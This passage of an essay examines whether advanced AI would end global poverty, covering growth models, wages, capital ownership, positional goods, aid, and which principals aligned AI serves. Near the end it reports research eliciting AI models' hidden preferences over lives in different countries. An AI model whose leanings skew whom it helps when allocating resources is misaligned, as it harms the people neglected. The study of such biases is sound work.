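Even so, poor countries do very well in this model. With the same numbers, their average income would rise from 4,200 dollars to about 22,000 in 25 years, compared with about 8,000 if they kept growing at 2.5 percent without AI. If the gains were at all widely shared within each country, they would end most extreme poverty. The model is therefore stronger evidence that delay would waste an enormous opportunity than that AI would leave the poor as they are. But poor countries get no boost for the first ten years, which is too late for children who die in that time.

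### How long the delay might be

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) studies how 25 technologies spread through 139 countries over two centuries. It plots each technology's use over time in each country. A curve shifted to the right means the technology arrived late, and a lower curve means the country uses it less than others do, even allowing for its income.

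Technologies took an average of 42 years after their invention to reach a country, but the lag has fallen from 130 years for mechanical spindles to 6 for the internet. Poor countries also trail rich ones by less than they used to, a change Comin (2016) calls dramatic. The slowest countries got the internet about 6 years later than the fastest, and mobile phones about 8 years later.

The gap in how intensively countries use technology, by contrast, is larger for recent inventions than for old ones. On average, non-Western countries use a technology about half as intensively as Western countries do. Between 1820 and 2000, average income in Western countries, a group that includes Japan, rose from 1.9 times to 7.2 times that of the rest. Comin and Mestieri can reproduce about three quarters of that increase from late arrival and lighter use of technologies alone. They don't try to explain why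 poor countries used the technologies less, and they discarded about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise.

AI has already arrived nearly everywhere in the narrow sense. Latham-Proença has a friend in Benin who uses ChatGPT all the time. But a chatbot on a phone is much easier to get than an automated factory, and only the factory would change the country's output very much. His ten-year estimate adds a few years for lighter use to the six to eight years for recent technologies. He thinks 15 or 20 years is also quite possible.

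Even 20 years could be optimistic, because that estimate assumes that poor countries eventually automate as fully as rich ones. The researcher Rasmus Andersen objected that many countries never finished adopting earlier technologies, and that electricity still doesn't reach everyone. In the model, a country that automated only half of its remaining human tasks would reach 7.7 percent growth instead of 18 percent. It would then keep falling further behind rich countries for as long as both kept growing. Latham-Proença accepts that his assumption is probably too optimistic about poor countries.

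### Would the gap close by itself?

A superintelligence could shorten the delay by doing the work of the chemical engineers a Nigerian factory can't find, and by making machine costs fall much faster. If those costs halved every year, a tenfold disadvantage would last only 3.3 years, and the final gap would be 1.7 times rather than 5 times. But the same progress would probably speed up growth in rich countries too. If the boost to growth tripled while the delay fell to a third, the gap would be just as wide and would open sooner.

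What happens afterwards matters just as much. Growth might stay high everywhere, which would make the gap permanent. Poor countries might catch up, either because growth slows in rich countries first or because poor countries grow faster. Growth could also keep accelerating, a case Latham-Proença thinks is too hard to analyse. Those who call the gap a brief interruption assume poor countries will catch up quickly. He thinks that requires growth to come from ideas those countries can copy for free rather than from machines they have to buy.

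Defenders have a good case that ideas would matter more than he allows. Once somebody has designed a better battery or a drought-resistant crop, another country can use the design without taking it away from anyone. Companies can keep designs secret or patent them, but secrets leak and patents expire. If robots can build more robots from local materials, a poor country might need only a small number to start with. A country that began with a hundredth of the machines it needed would take 28 years to build the rest if its stock grew by 18 percent a year, but less than seven if it doubled every year.

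Many economists doubt that anything like this growth will happen. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, describes three scenarios. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to yearly GDP growth by 2030. Poor countries would then lose little if the new wealth didn't reach them, but the rest of the world would also have little of it to share.

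### Cheap workers with nothing to sell

The model leaves out trade, which is how poor countries have usually caught up. South Korea's advisers once told it to grow rice, because that was what it did best, but it built factories instead (Korinek and Stiglitz 2021, *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*). Korinek and Stiglitz expect poor countries to lose the chance to catch up through exports as machines take over the work that their cheap labour now does.

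They also think some countries could become poorer in absolute terms. A densely populated country might export clothes to pay for imported food. If robots elsewhere make clothes more cheaply, its workers' wages could fall below what they need to buy enough food, as happens to Sen's fisherman when the price of fish falls relative to rice.

Countries that sell raw materials face a similar danger if AI helps factories use less material. Suppose the world produces 100 units of output, and raw materials earn 20 percent of its value, all of it going to one exporting country. AI then raises output to 120 but cuts the materials' share to 15 percent. The world is a fifth richer, but the exporter's income has fallen from 20 to 18. A government could tax the winners to compensate the losers within its own country, but Korinek and Stiglitz point out that nobody has the power to do this across borders.

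In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect catch-up growth to slow or end. They argue that poor countries have been able to grow quickly because they have many workers who could produce far more with modern equipment. Once machines can work without people, that advantage disappears, and a country's relative income depends on how much capital it had at the start. Oil or minerals would help some countries, but natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own many of those in poor countries.

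It is unclear how much poor countries have been catching up with rich ones, and so how much progress they could lose. The economists Dev Patel, Justin Sandefur and Arvind Subramanian, who had earlier reported that poor countries were catching up, revisited the question in *We Were Wrong About Convergence* (2026).

The threat to exports also depends on whether robots can do physical work. If AI could do only office work, countries with many young workers could specialise in farming and manufacturing, and richer foreigners might buy more of what they produce. Latham-Proença concedes that his argument would then be much weaker. If robots can do physical work too, he expects demand to grow mainly for minerals and tourism, and sees no reason why Ethiopia's clothing factories would do better than they do now.

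### What happens to wages

Workers in rich countries could lose their incomes for the same reason. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, explains this by what was scarce in each period of history. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce, and populations grew until most people earned barely enough to survive. Then the number of machines began to grow much faster than the number of workers, so workers became scarce. Output in advanced countries has since grown about 20-fold, and wages have risen with it. Korinek writes industrial output as *F*(*K*, *L*), where *K* is capital and *L* is labour. After AGI and the robots to go with it, output becomes *F*(*K*, *L* + *M*), where *M* stands for machines that can do anything a worker can. Because *M* is added to *L*, workers are no scarcer than machines, and factories can always make more machines.

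No employer would pay a worker more than it costs to have a machine do the same job. If that cost is $50,000 a year, the worker can still earn a good wage. If it falls to $1,000 a year, the worker can earn at most $2.74 a day, which is below the World Bank's line for extreme poverty. Cheap machines would also make many goods cheaper, so $1,000 might buy more than it does today.

In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages depend on whether automation outpaces the growth of capital. Automation takes tasks away from workers, but new capital makes the remaining workers more productive. Wages can rise forever if there are always enough harder tasks that only people can do, but they collapse if machines eventually manage even the hardest human task. Wages collapse in both scenarios that reach AGI, one within 20 years and the other within five, even though output grows up to ten times faster than usual.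 In another scenario, a burst of automation makes wages collapse before machines can do everything, but wages recover once capital has caught up.

Societies could keep wages up by reserving enough jobs, such as priest and judge, for people. They could also slow automation, but they would give up more and more output. Customers may also keep preferring human teachers or musicians, though it is hard to see how the whole world could earn a living that way.

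### Who owns the machines

If people can't live on wages, their income depends on what they own. Trammell and Patel think the French economist Thomas Piketty was wrong about the past when he argued in 2013 that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated more capital, each piece of it earned less and the workers who used it earned more. This has kept capital's share of income between about 20 and 40 percent in rich countries. Robots that can use tools without human workers would remove this limit, and Trammell and Patel expect capital's share to approach 100 percent.

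Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. If all income came from wealth, and every kind of wealth earned the same return, the income coefficient would rise to about 0.75. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But some kinds of wealth would earn more than others. Poorer Americans who own anything mostly own a house, which does little to help build robots. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all. Some of the fastest-growing companies are private, so ordinary savers can't buy their shares.

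Some of this can happen without full automation. *Uneven Growth*, a theoretical study, finds that automation already tends to raise the return on wealth and can leave the lowest incomes stagnant.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, criticizes Trammell and Patel's argument for mixing separate questions, such as how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, objects that economic debates about AI often rest on unstated assumptions that are false or even absurd. One doubtful assumption is that today's shareholders will still own the robots long after the economy has changed beyond recognition, since a majority that owns nothing could vote to change the rules.

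Trammell and Patel think redistribution would become easier in some ways. Governments wouldn't need to let people keep high incomes to get them to work hard, and voters tend to think inherited wealth is less deserved than wages. But a ruler with a robot army could ignore voters. And even in a healthy democracy, a poor Malian couldn't vote for a share of an American company's profits the way a poor American could.

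### How far cheap goods would help

Defenders can reply that people don't need to own much if everything is nearly free. A farmer with a cheap phone could have a doctor, a teacher and a lawyer whenever she needed one, which would be a huge improvement whatever happened to her country's share of world income. But she would gain less if food didn't get cheaper too. Suppose she lives on 2 dollars a day and spends half of it on food. If everything else became ten times cheaper, her usual purchases would cost 1.10 dollars, so she would be about 1.8 times as well off. Even if everything else were free, she would only be twice as well off. And someone who had lost their whole income couldn't buy food even if it were cheap.

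However, ending poverty requires far less redistribution than preventing inequality. Trammell and Patel think a tax on natural resources would not stop the owners of robots from becoming much richer than everyone else, because it can't raise more than those resources earn. That is now about 5 percent of world income, and they think the share may stay low for a long time. But if world output grew tenfold, to about 1,000 trillion dollars a year, and the share stayed at 5 percent, the tax could raise up to 50 trillion. Shared among 8 billion people, that would be about 6,000 dollars each a year, or 17 dollars a day. Even a small part of this would end extreme poverty, if the countries that collected the tax were willing to send the money abroad.

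### Plans to share the gains

Korinek and Stiglitz argue that AI will enrich many people who did nothing to bring it about, so governments could tax those gains without discouraging useful work. Trammell and Patel want a steep worldwide tax on capital, with especially high rates on large inheritances. The tax would have to be worldwide because owners can move their investments. Suppose someone has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax. If the owner sends all new investment to the other country, they will have twice as much there after about a decade if capital earns 5 percent a year, or after a year if it earns 100 percent. A tax haven that attracted enough robots might even outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it.

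Governments took a small step in this direction in 2021, when more than 130 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15 percent tax on their profits wherever they operate. Many countries began to apply the rule in 2024. But in January 2026 governments agreed to exempt companies based in the United States from its main provisions, and most of the leading AI companies are American. The governments that collect the tax also have no duty to share the revenue with poorer countries.

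A public fund could give people a share of the profits directly. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend, usually between 1,000 and 2,000 dollars, from a fund it built with oil money. A fund that owned shares in AI companies could do the same. Norway could easily afford one, but Mali would need someone else to pay for it.

Countries can also share products instead of money. Under the pandemic agreement that WHO members adopted in 2025, participating manufacturers would set aside 20 percent of their vaccines, tests and treatments for the WHO during a pandemic and donate at least half of that. The members left the detailed rules for a later annex. An agreement on AI could similarly reserve computing power or free licences for poor countries, which would cost companies with spare capacity less than giving cash.

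AI companies could also promise now to give away part of their profits if those profits ever grow larger than any company's have been. *The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposes putting this promise in a contract. Suppose a company promised 20 percent of any profit above 1 percent of world output. With world output at 100 trillion dollars, a company that made 2 trillion a year in profit would owe 200 billion a year. This is close to the 211 billion that *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* gives as the yearly cost of nearly ending extreme poverty in 34 countries. The promise costs little today because such profits are unlikely, but that also makes it hard to know whether a company would keep it.

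Some AI companies and their founders have made smaller promises. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he and Anthropic's other founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, though they can choose the recipients. OpenAI went further in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything beyond that to the nonprofit that controlled it. In October 2025, it replaced the cap with ordinary shares. The nonprofit received about 26 percent of the shares, worth some 130 billion dollars at the time, and said it would spend an initial 25 billion on health and on protecting society from AI's risks.

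## Can poverty end if land and social rank stay scarce?

If one of these plans made everyone on Earth ten times richer, they still couldn't all live by the sea or go to their country's best university. Economist Fred Hirsch's *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) divides the economy into a material part, where better technology keeps raising output, and a positional part, where it can't. The material part includes rice, vaccines and washing machines, while the positional part includes beach houses, Old Master paintings and top jobs.

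Hirsch never defined positional goods clearly, and later writers have used the term in different ways. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, concludes that Hirsch meant scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed. People would want a stretch of coast for the swimming and the view even if they never compared themselves with anyone. The economist Robert Frank uses the term for goods that people judge largely by comparison, such as a suit for a job interview, which should look at least as good as the other candidates' suits. The difference matters because people can sometimes create more usable land, or share what it earns, but they can't create more first places in a ranking.

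Hirsch expected that when too many people want a positional good, they will crowd it, bid up its price or work harder to qualify for it. Suppose ten candidates compete for three senior jobs, and each studies for two extra years. The employer still picks the same three, after a combined twenty years of extra study. That study is wasted unless it makes the candidates better at something. Tyssedal points out that this can happen even if nobody cares about status, because the jobs may be pleasant. Excellent AI tutors would help all ten candidates equally, so seven would still not get a senior job.

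### Ten seafront plots

A town has a hundred households and ten seafront plots, which the council rents out each year to the highest bidders. Each household will pay up to a quarter of its income for a plot. The eleventh-richest household earns 60,000 dollars, so it stops bidding at 15,000, and the ten richest get the plots for just over that. AI then multiplies every income by ten. The eleventh-richest household now earns 600,000 dollars and stops bidding at 150,000, so the same ten households get the plots and pay ten times the rent.

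Meanwhile, food and medicine have become almost free. A household that used to earn 20,000 dollars and spend 8,000 of it on them now earns 200,000 and spends a tiny share of it on them. It is far better off, but no more able to afford a sea view. Cheap food may even push the rent up further. If the eleventh-richest household has so little else to buy that it will spend half its income on a plot, the rent rises to 300,000 dollars, twenty times what it was.

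Hirsch thought growth disappoints people in rich countries because, once they have enough food, clothing and shelter, they want things that growth can't multiply. *Are there social limits to growth?*, a discussion paper from Statistics Norway, questions whether richer societies must put more effort into chasing status, because the price of status changes too. If keeping ahead of the neighbours gets more expensive, some people may stop trying.

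House prices partly fit the seafront example. *No Price Like Home* (Knoll, Schularick and Steger, 2017) traces them in 14 rich countries back to 1870. After inflation, prices hardly changed until the mid-twentieth century, then climbed steeply, and by 2012 they were about three times their 1900 level. The economists treated each house as a building plus the land under it, and used construction costs to estimate land's share of the rise. Land accounted for more than 80 percent of the rise between 1950 and 2012 if it makes up half of a home's value, and more than 70 percent if it makes up a quarter.

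But Knoll and colleagues also found that residential land prices stayed roughly flat for decades before that, while populations and incomes grew substantially. One likely reason is that railways and trams kept bringing more land within reach of city jobs. Later planning rules probably had the opposite effect on supply by limiting what people could build. The supply of well-placed land therefore depends on transport and law as well as geography, and AI could plausibly improve transport.

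### Poor compared with whom?

The European Union counts people as at risk of poverty if their income, adjusted for household size, is below 60 percent of the national median. Suppose five households of the same size earn 8,000, 15,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 60,000 euros. The median is 20,000 and the line is 12,000, so only the poorest household falls below it. If every income rises tenfold, the median becomes 200,000 and the line 120,000. The poorest household now earns 80,000 euros and still counts as at risk of poverty. Raising every income by the same proportion never changes who falls below the line, because the line rises by that proportion too.

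The World Bank's line for extreme poverty, by contrast, stays at 3 dollars a day no matter how rich other people become. If all incomes rose tenfold, someone who lives on 2 dollars a day would have 20. Hardly anyone lives on less than 30 cents a day, so extreme poverty would almost vanish, while the European rate would not change.

A household with 80,000 euros could still be poor, because what people need to take part in society depends partly on what others have. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that a labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, although the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. Today it is hard to apply for many jobs without a phone or a computer, which nobody needed a century ago. If schools and employers come to assume that everyone has an expensive AI assistant, a well-fed person without one could be shut out of education and work.

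Still, a society can end relative poverty through redistribution, though not through growth alone. The poorest household only has to reach the poverty line, which it can do while remaining the poorest. In the example, moving 4,000 euros from the richest household to the poorest would lift the poorest to the line without changing the median. By the European measure, the relative poverty rate in recent years has been about 10 percent in Czechia and more than 20 percent in Latvia.

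### Does other people's wealth make people unhappy?

In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published a survey of 257 students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health. Respondents chose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half preferred the smaller income that put them ahead. Far fewer chose that way about holidays, and most would rather have four weeks when others had eight than two weeks when others had one.

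*Are Positional Concerns Stronger in Some Domains than in Others?* (Solnick and Hemenway, 2005) returned to the question of which goods people value more when they have more than others. *Mea Culpa*, a blog post by the economist Robin Hanson, lists other surveys on the same question. In one, Swedes cared a lot about how their income and cars compared with other people's, but less about how their leisure and car safety compared. In another, people compared houses and cars more than holidays and insurance. If health is more like safety than like cars, people will value a cure even if everybody else gets it too.

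Hypothetical choices are weak evidence about what people want. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the answers depend on the survey's design and on how much respondents know, and that people's actual choices show more interest in real income. Migration supports this. Many nurses move from Manila to London, even though they may go from earning more than most of their neighbours to earning less. However, they may still compare themselves with people in Manila.

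Luttmer (2005), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, compared Americans' reports of their happiness with average earnings in their area, rather than asking hypothetical questions. Among people with the same income, those with richer neighbours were less happy. Luttmer estimated that a rise in neighbours' earnings reduced happiness about as much as a similar fall in a person's own income. If that were true everywhere, raising all incomes at the same rate would not make people happier.

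But envy is only one possible reason for the pattern. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) found that Americans did better when people in their own postal district were richer, and worse when people across the wider region were richer. Richer neighbours can pay for better schools and parks, while a richer region has a higher cost of living. Some of the unhappiness that looks like envy may therefore come from high rents, which building more homes could lower.

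Economists have argued for fifty years about whether growth makes whole countries happier. In 1974 Richard Easterlin reported that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that average happiness had not risen along with American incomes since the 1940s. If people judge their income against other people's, that would explain both facts. In 2008 Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers used data from many more countries and found that people in richer ones were more satisfied, with roughly the same gain for each doubling of income. Easterlin replied that over periods of ten years or more, countries that grew faster did not become happier faster.

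If Stevenson and Wolfers are right, going from $2 a day to $20 improves a person's life as much as going from $200 to $2,000. The case for making rich countries richer is weak if Easterlin is right. But average happiness is a poor measure of what medicine achieves, because happiness surveys leave out children who have died of malaria.

### The very poor

Hirsch was writing about people who already had enough to eat. In *Note Biografiche*, his family's memoir of him, his son Philip asks whether the theory applies only to affluent societies. Philip, a geographer who studies Southeast Asia, thinks it partly depends on culture. Thailand's new middle class has started buying very expensive golf club memberships, but competition for schooling in East and Southeast Asia may go back further than in Europe.

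Surveys in poorer countries give mixed results. Martin Ravallion and Michael Lokshin found that only a better-off minority in Malawi seemed to mind having less than others. In South Africa, Geeta Kingdon and John Knight found that people were more satisfied when their close neighbours were richer, perhaps because those neighbours helped in bad times. Among Americans too, comparison may matter more at higher incomes. In one version of the income question, 33 percent put relative income first when choosing between $50,000 and $100,000, compared with 48 percent when choosing between $200,000 and $400,000.

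A result from Kenya is a partial exception. When GiveDirectly gave cash to some households in poor villages, Johannes Haushofer and colleagues found that neighbours who received nothing became less satisfied with their lives, though the effect faded. This is a better argument for paying everyone in a village than for paying no one. On balance, comparison with others seems to matter less to people who lack food and medicine, and most of this debate is about them.

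### When landlords take the gains

Hunger and curable disease are material problems, so Hirsch's argument does not rule out ending them. A malaria vaccine protects a child just as well when every other child has had it. The main exception is people who own nothing and have to rent the land they live on. David Ricardo argued in 1817 that growth would mostly enrich landlords, because nobody can produce more land.

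Ricardo's own theory of rent also implies a limit on how much landlords can take. Suppose a family in Nairobi could move to free land outside the city, but would earn 2 dollars a day less there. Its landlord can charge up to 2 dollars a day for the location. If the family also received 3 dollars a day in aid wherever it lived, it would still lose only 2 dollars a day by moving, so the landlord couldn't raise the rent to take the aid. And if AI took over the city's jobs, the family would have less reason to pay to live near them.

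This protection disappears if there is no cheap land to move to. A landowner who can earn 20,000 dollars a year by covering a hectare with solar panels for a data centre won't rent it to a farmer for 200. In Bengal, rising incomes in Calcutta priced rural labourers out of the rice market, and demand for land to run machines could price people out of land in the same way. Homes need little space, since 8 billion people living as densely as Parisians would fit into an area the size of Paraguay, but farms need far more. A worldwide shortage would probably take decades of very fast growth to develop, though a local one could come much sooner.

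Many of the rural poor have at least a customary right to the land they farm. If its price rose a hundredfold, they could become rich by selling or leasing it. But a powerful neighbour would also have more reason to take it, so they would need courts that protected their claim.

### Sharing land and making more of it

In the seafront example, the council collects 1.5 million dollars a year in rent after incomes rise. If it shares this equally, each of the hundred households gets 15,000 dollars, including the ninety that live inland. A land value tax can do the same where the plots have private owners. *Does Georgism Work?* explains the idea, which goes back to the nineteenth-century writer Henry George. The government taxes as close as it can to 100 percent of the land's rental value and does not tax the buildings.

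Most taxes discourage people from producing the things they tax, but a land tax doesn't, because nobody produces land. Landlords can't easily pass the tax on, because tenants already pay as much as the next bidder would. The obstacle is political, since recent home buyers would lose much of what they paid for the land, and in many rich countries most households own their homes.

Hirsch's son Donald suggests another way to share scarce things, such as road space in London. The city could give every resident the same allowance and let them trade it. Poorer residents would probably sell theirs to richer ones. Donald isn't sure whether that matters, since the sellers would choose to sell and would have the money.

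The town could also replace each of its ten seafront houses with a block of ten flats, so that all hundred households had a sea view. The beach might be crowded, but households would no longer have to be among the ten richest to live there. *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth* (2016), a blog post, calls Hirsch's conclusion needlessly gloomy for a similar reason: many supposedly positional goods, such as good jobs, can multiply. A country can have many more good universities, even though only one can be the best. When the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put its course materials online for free, it stressed that they were not the same as an MIT education. AI tutors could shrink the difference in what students learn, but if everyone had an MIT degree, it would be worth less to employers.

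A superintelligence might eventually build settlements in space, which would add a great deal of room but no land in sought-after places such as central Paris. Virtual worlds could give everyone a convincing beach at almost no cost. But people sometimes want a thing partly because others can't have it. In 2021 a company paid about 2.4 million dollars for plots in Decentraland, a virtual world whose makers had chosen to limit the supply of land, though they could have made it unlimited.

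### Can everyone have high status?

Rank is harder to multiply than land. In a town of a hundred people with a single ranking, only ten can be in the top tenth. If the townspeople also care about chess, baking, choirs and fifty other pursuits, many more can be near the top of something. This works only if they don't all agree on which pursuit matters most. If everyone secretly cares most about wealth, the best baker still has low status if she is only the 73rd richest person in town.

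Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a world where people have built superintelligence safely, governed it well and no longer need to work. According to Shortform's *1-Page Book Summary of Deep Utopia*, Bostrom holds that social status stays scarce even in that world. A society could try to give everyone high status by adding new people at the bottom, but it would have to keep growing exponentially. If each person wanted ten others below them, today's 8 billion people would need 80 billion newcomers, who would need 800 billion more. Some people may also want to be the only owner of a particular painting, or the only person someone else loves. If two people want this of the same painting or the same person, no amount of wealth can satisfy both.

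Bostrom suggests that people in such a world could play games and sports. *Book Review*, a discussion of the book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, raises the concern that technology would spoil them. If people had robot bodies, the richest player could buy the best one and win. Players could agree to use identical bodies, much as climbers today choose not to take a helicopter up the mountain, but somebody would have to enforce the rule.

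The desire for status might even let people without property earn money from their labor. Once machines can make excellent furniture for almost nothing, a machine-made table will no longer impress guests, and a rich host may pay a great deal for a table that took a carpenter three months to make. Human time would be among the few things that robots couldn't make more of. Some of the poor could earn a living this way if enough rich people were willing to buy human work from poor countries such as Malawi.

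## Whose priorities would an aligned AI serve?

People who own nothing would depend on what the owners of AI want, whether that is to buy handmade goods or to end malaria. An aligned AI pursues its principals' goals, and animals, people not yet born and most of the world's poor are not among those principals.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things an AI could align with: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Suppose a farmer in Malawi is losing her sight to a parasite, and a retired engineer in Seattle has a superintelligent AI. If the AI follows his instructions, or what he means by them, it will help her only if he asks it to.

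An AI that goes by revealed preferences infers what a person wants from what they do. If someone buys a boat and gives nothing to charity, it will conclude that they prefer boats. This method wouldn't help a poor farmer much. She buys no medicine because she can't afford it, but the AI could infer that she doesn't want it. Gabriel also cites Sen's point that people who have had hard lives often learn to want less.

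The engineer's informed preferences are what he would want if he knew the facts and reasoned well. He might pay for her treatment if he knew about her, but he could know everything about her and still prefer the boat. An AI that served everybody's interests would help her, because sight is good for her whether or not she expects to keep it. But somebody would first have to decide that "everybody" includes her, and how to weigh her sight against his boat. Gabriel favours aligning AI with values, meaning what a person or society believes an AI morally ought to do. These can include duties to strangers, animals and future people, depending on whose values they are.

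Future people can't give an AI instructions or make purchases for it to observe. The AI would protect them mainly because people alive now care about their grandchildren, but Gabriel thinks people care less about more distant generations. Animals would count only as far as the AI's principals cared about them.

### Why engineers can't settle the question

Gabriel argues that no technical method avoids the need to choose what an AI should be aligned with. An AI could learn values from human behaviour, but somebody has to decide whose behaviour, and what people do is a poor guide to what they should do. Even if a philosopher found the true moral theory, most of the world might not accept it, and building it into a powerful AI would force it on them. He therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles for AI when people will go on disagreeing about morality.

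One option is to start from what people already agree on, such as human rights. Most people accept a right not to suffer violence, but the right the farmer needs, to food or medicine, has much less support in practice. Another option comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they didn't know who they would be. Someone who might turn out to be the farmer would want AI to help people like her. On the strongest version of this idea, AI would have to benefit the world's worst-off people to count as aligned. The third option is to combine everyone's views, for example by voting.

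Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) point out in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that most technical work is based on a scenario with one person and one AI, which leaves out the farmer.

### Dollars and votes

Suppose an AI can do the work of 1,000 researchers and has two possible projects, a cure for baldness and a drug for the farmer's parasite. In one rich country, 10 million people would pay 500 dollars each for the baldness cure, a total of 5 billion dollars. The parasite infects 100 million people, who could pay 2 dollars each for the drug, a total of 200 million dollars. If the AI divides its effort in proportion to what people will pay, it does the work of 962 researchers on baldness and 38 on the parasite.

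Now suppose the rich country's government takes control of the AI and lets residents vote, and the AI divides its effort in proportion to the votes. Only 100,000 of the infected people live there. If people vote only for a treatment they need themselves, baldness gets 990 researchers and the parasite gets 10. The farmer is worse off than when she had 2 dollars to spend, because she can't vote. If the whole world votes, and nobody outside the rich country cares about baldness, the parasite gets 909 researchers.

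Counting votes doesn't account for how much each person stands to gain. Even in the worldwide vote, a fatal disease with a million sufferers would get less attention than baldness. But people sometimes vote for things they don't need themselves. If the rich country has another 90 million voters and one in five of them votes for the parasite drug out of sympathy, the drug will get 644 researchers. On a real ballot, it would also have to compete with cures for those voters' own back and knee problems.

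An AI that could do the work of a million researchers would devote the work of 38,000 to the parasite even if it allocated effort only by what people could pay. That may be far more than the drug requires, though someone would still have to fund the trials. A small share of a superintelligence's effort could be enough, so it matters whether the poor would get any.

### Would people mostly help themselves?

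Matthew Barnett, who researches the economics of AI, argued in 2023 that people would mostly use aligned AI to increase their own consumption. He reasoned that having an AI that does what you want is a lot like being richer, and we already know what people do with money. He cited figures from 2019 in which a typical American household put 3.1 percent of its spending into gifts and charity. Little of that helps people like the farmer. *Giving USA*, a yearly count of American donations, puts international causes at about 6 percent of the total. If the typical household divides its giving the same way, about 0.2 percent of its spending goes to international causes.

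A company could build a benevolent AI instead, but Barnett doubts that many people would buy one. Employers want workers who work for them rather than for all of humanity. He expects aligned AIs to obey the law and respect moral norms, but those norms will permit whatever most people want to do. For example, many people eat meat even though they dislike the suffering of farmed animals.

Barnett doesn't think selfishness is always bad. If everyone were rich and spent their money on themselves, everyone might live well. His argument gives reason to worry mainly about people who have no money to spend, and about animals.

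One objection is that extra wealth does less and less to satisfy selfish desires. Someone with a hundred houses gains little from another, but saving a hundredth child from malaria matters as much as saving the first. Barnett replied that people today are far richer than their ancestors but don't obviously give away a larger share. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the researchers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, adds that billionaires own about 16 trillion dollars. If that earns 5 percent a year, they give away about 6 percent of their income, or 50 billion dollars out of 800 billion.

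### What rich countries give

People also help strangers through their taxes. The mostly rich countries in the OECD's aid committee gave about 0.5 percent of their national income in aid in 1960, a little over 0.2 percent around 2000 and 0.33 percent in 2024. Most have never reached the 0.7 percent target the United Nations set in 1970. Some of the money is spent inside the donor country, because governments may count part of what they spend on housing refugees as aid.

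Average income in these countries more than tripled over the same period, so aid per donor citizen roughly doubled even though its share of income fell. This helps the defenders more than Barnett's figures suggest. Aid came to about 212 billion dollars in 2024. If donors' incomes grew tenfold and they kept giving 0.33 percent of their income, aid would be about 2.1 trillion dollars a year, ten times the estimated cost of nearly ending extreme poverty in 34 countries. Extreme poverty could therefore end even if Barnett is right about how selfish people are, provided that the share held steady and the money went to the poorest.

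Several rich countries are cutting the share of national income they give as aid, though none of the big donors has become much poorer. In 2025 the United States closed USAID, its main aid agency, and Germany, France and Britain also made or announced cuts. Britain is reducing its aid in stages from 0.5 percent of national income to 0.3 percent by 2027 to spend more on defence. In mid-2025 the OECD projected that total aid would fall by 9 to 17 percent that year. The Global Fund for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria raised 11.3 billion dollars from donors in November 2025, down from 15.7 billion three years earlier.

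Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2025 that the American cuts could cause more than 14 million extra deaths by 2030, including 4.5 million among children under five. They compared death rates in countries that had received more and less money from USAID, and projected what would happen without most of it. Their figure may be much too high, since other governments could replace some of the money and the countries differed in other ways. The Gates Foundation's more modest projection, from December 2025, was that about 200,000 more children would die that year than in 2024, which would be the first rise this century.

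### What AI companies promise outsiders

OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to making AGI benefit all of humanity, and Google DeepMind describes its mission in similar words. The rules that companies write for their models are narrower. In its *Model Spec*, OpenAI ranks its own instructions above those of developers who build on its models, and developers' instructions above users'. In the 2025 version, OpenAI told models to consider its aim of benefiting humanity when interpreting the rules, but never to act mainly for that purpose unless instructed to.

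Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude acts on behalf of Anthropic, the businesses that use Claude, and individual users. Anthropic also asks Claude to care about other people and weigh harms to them, and it hopes that models like Claude will help end diseases and lift billions of people out of poverty. But if a bank uses Claude to process mortgages, Claude isn't supposed to spend the bank's money on fighting malaria.

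These limits make sense because an AI that acted on its own idea of what is good for humanity would be dangerous if that idea were wrong. But they leave the farmer much better protected from harm than from neglect. A model should refuse to help someone poison her well, but no rule requires it to spend any time helping her.

### How models weigh lives in different countries

The instructions an AI receives often leave room for judgement. If a foundation asks an AI where to spend its money, any leaning the model has towards one country could affect who gets help. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (*Utility Engineering*, 2025) looked for such leanings by asking models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B".

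The researchers then searched for scores that best explained the answers. If outcome *x* has an average score μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), the chance that the model picks *x* over *y* is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

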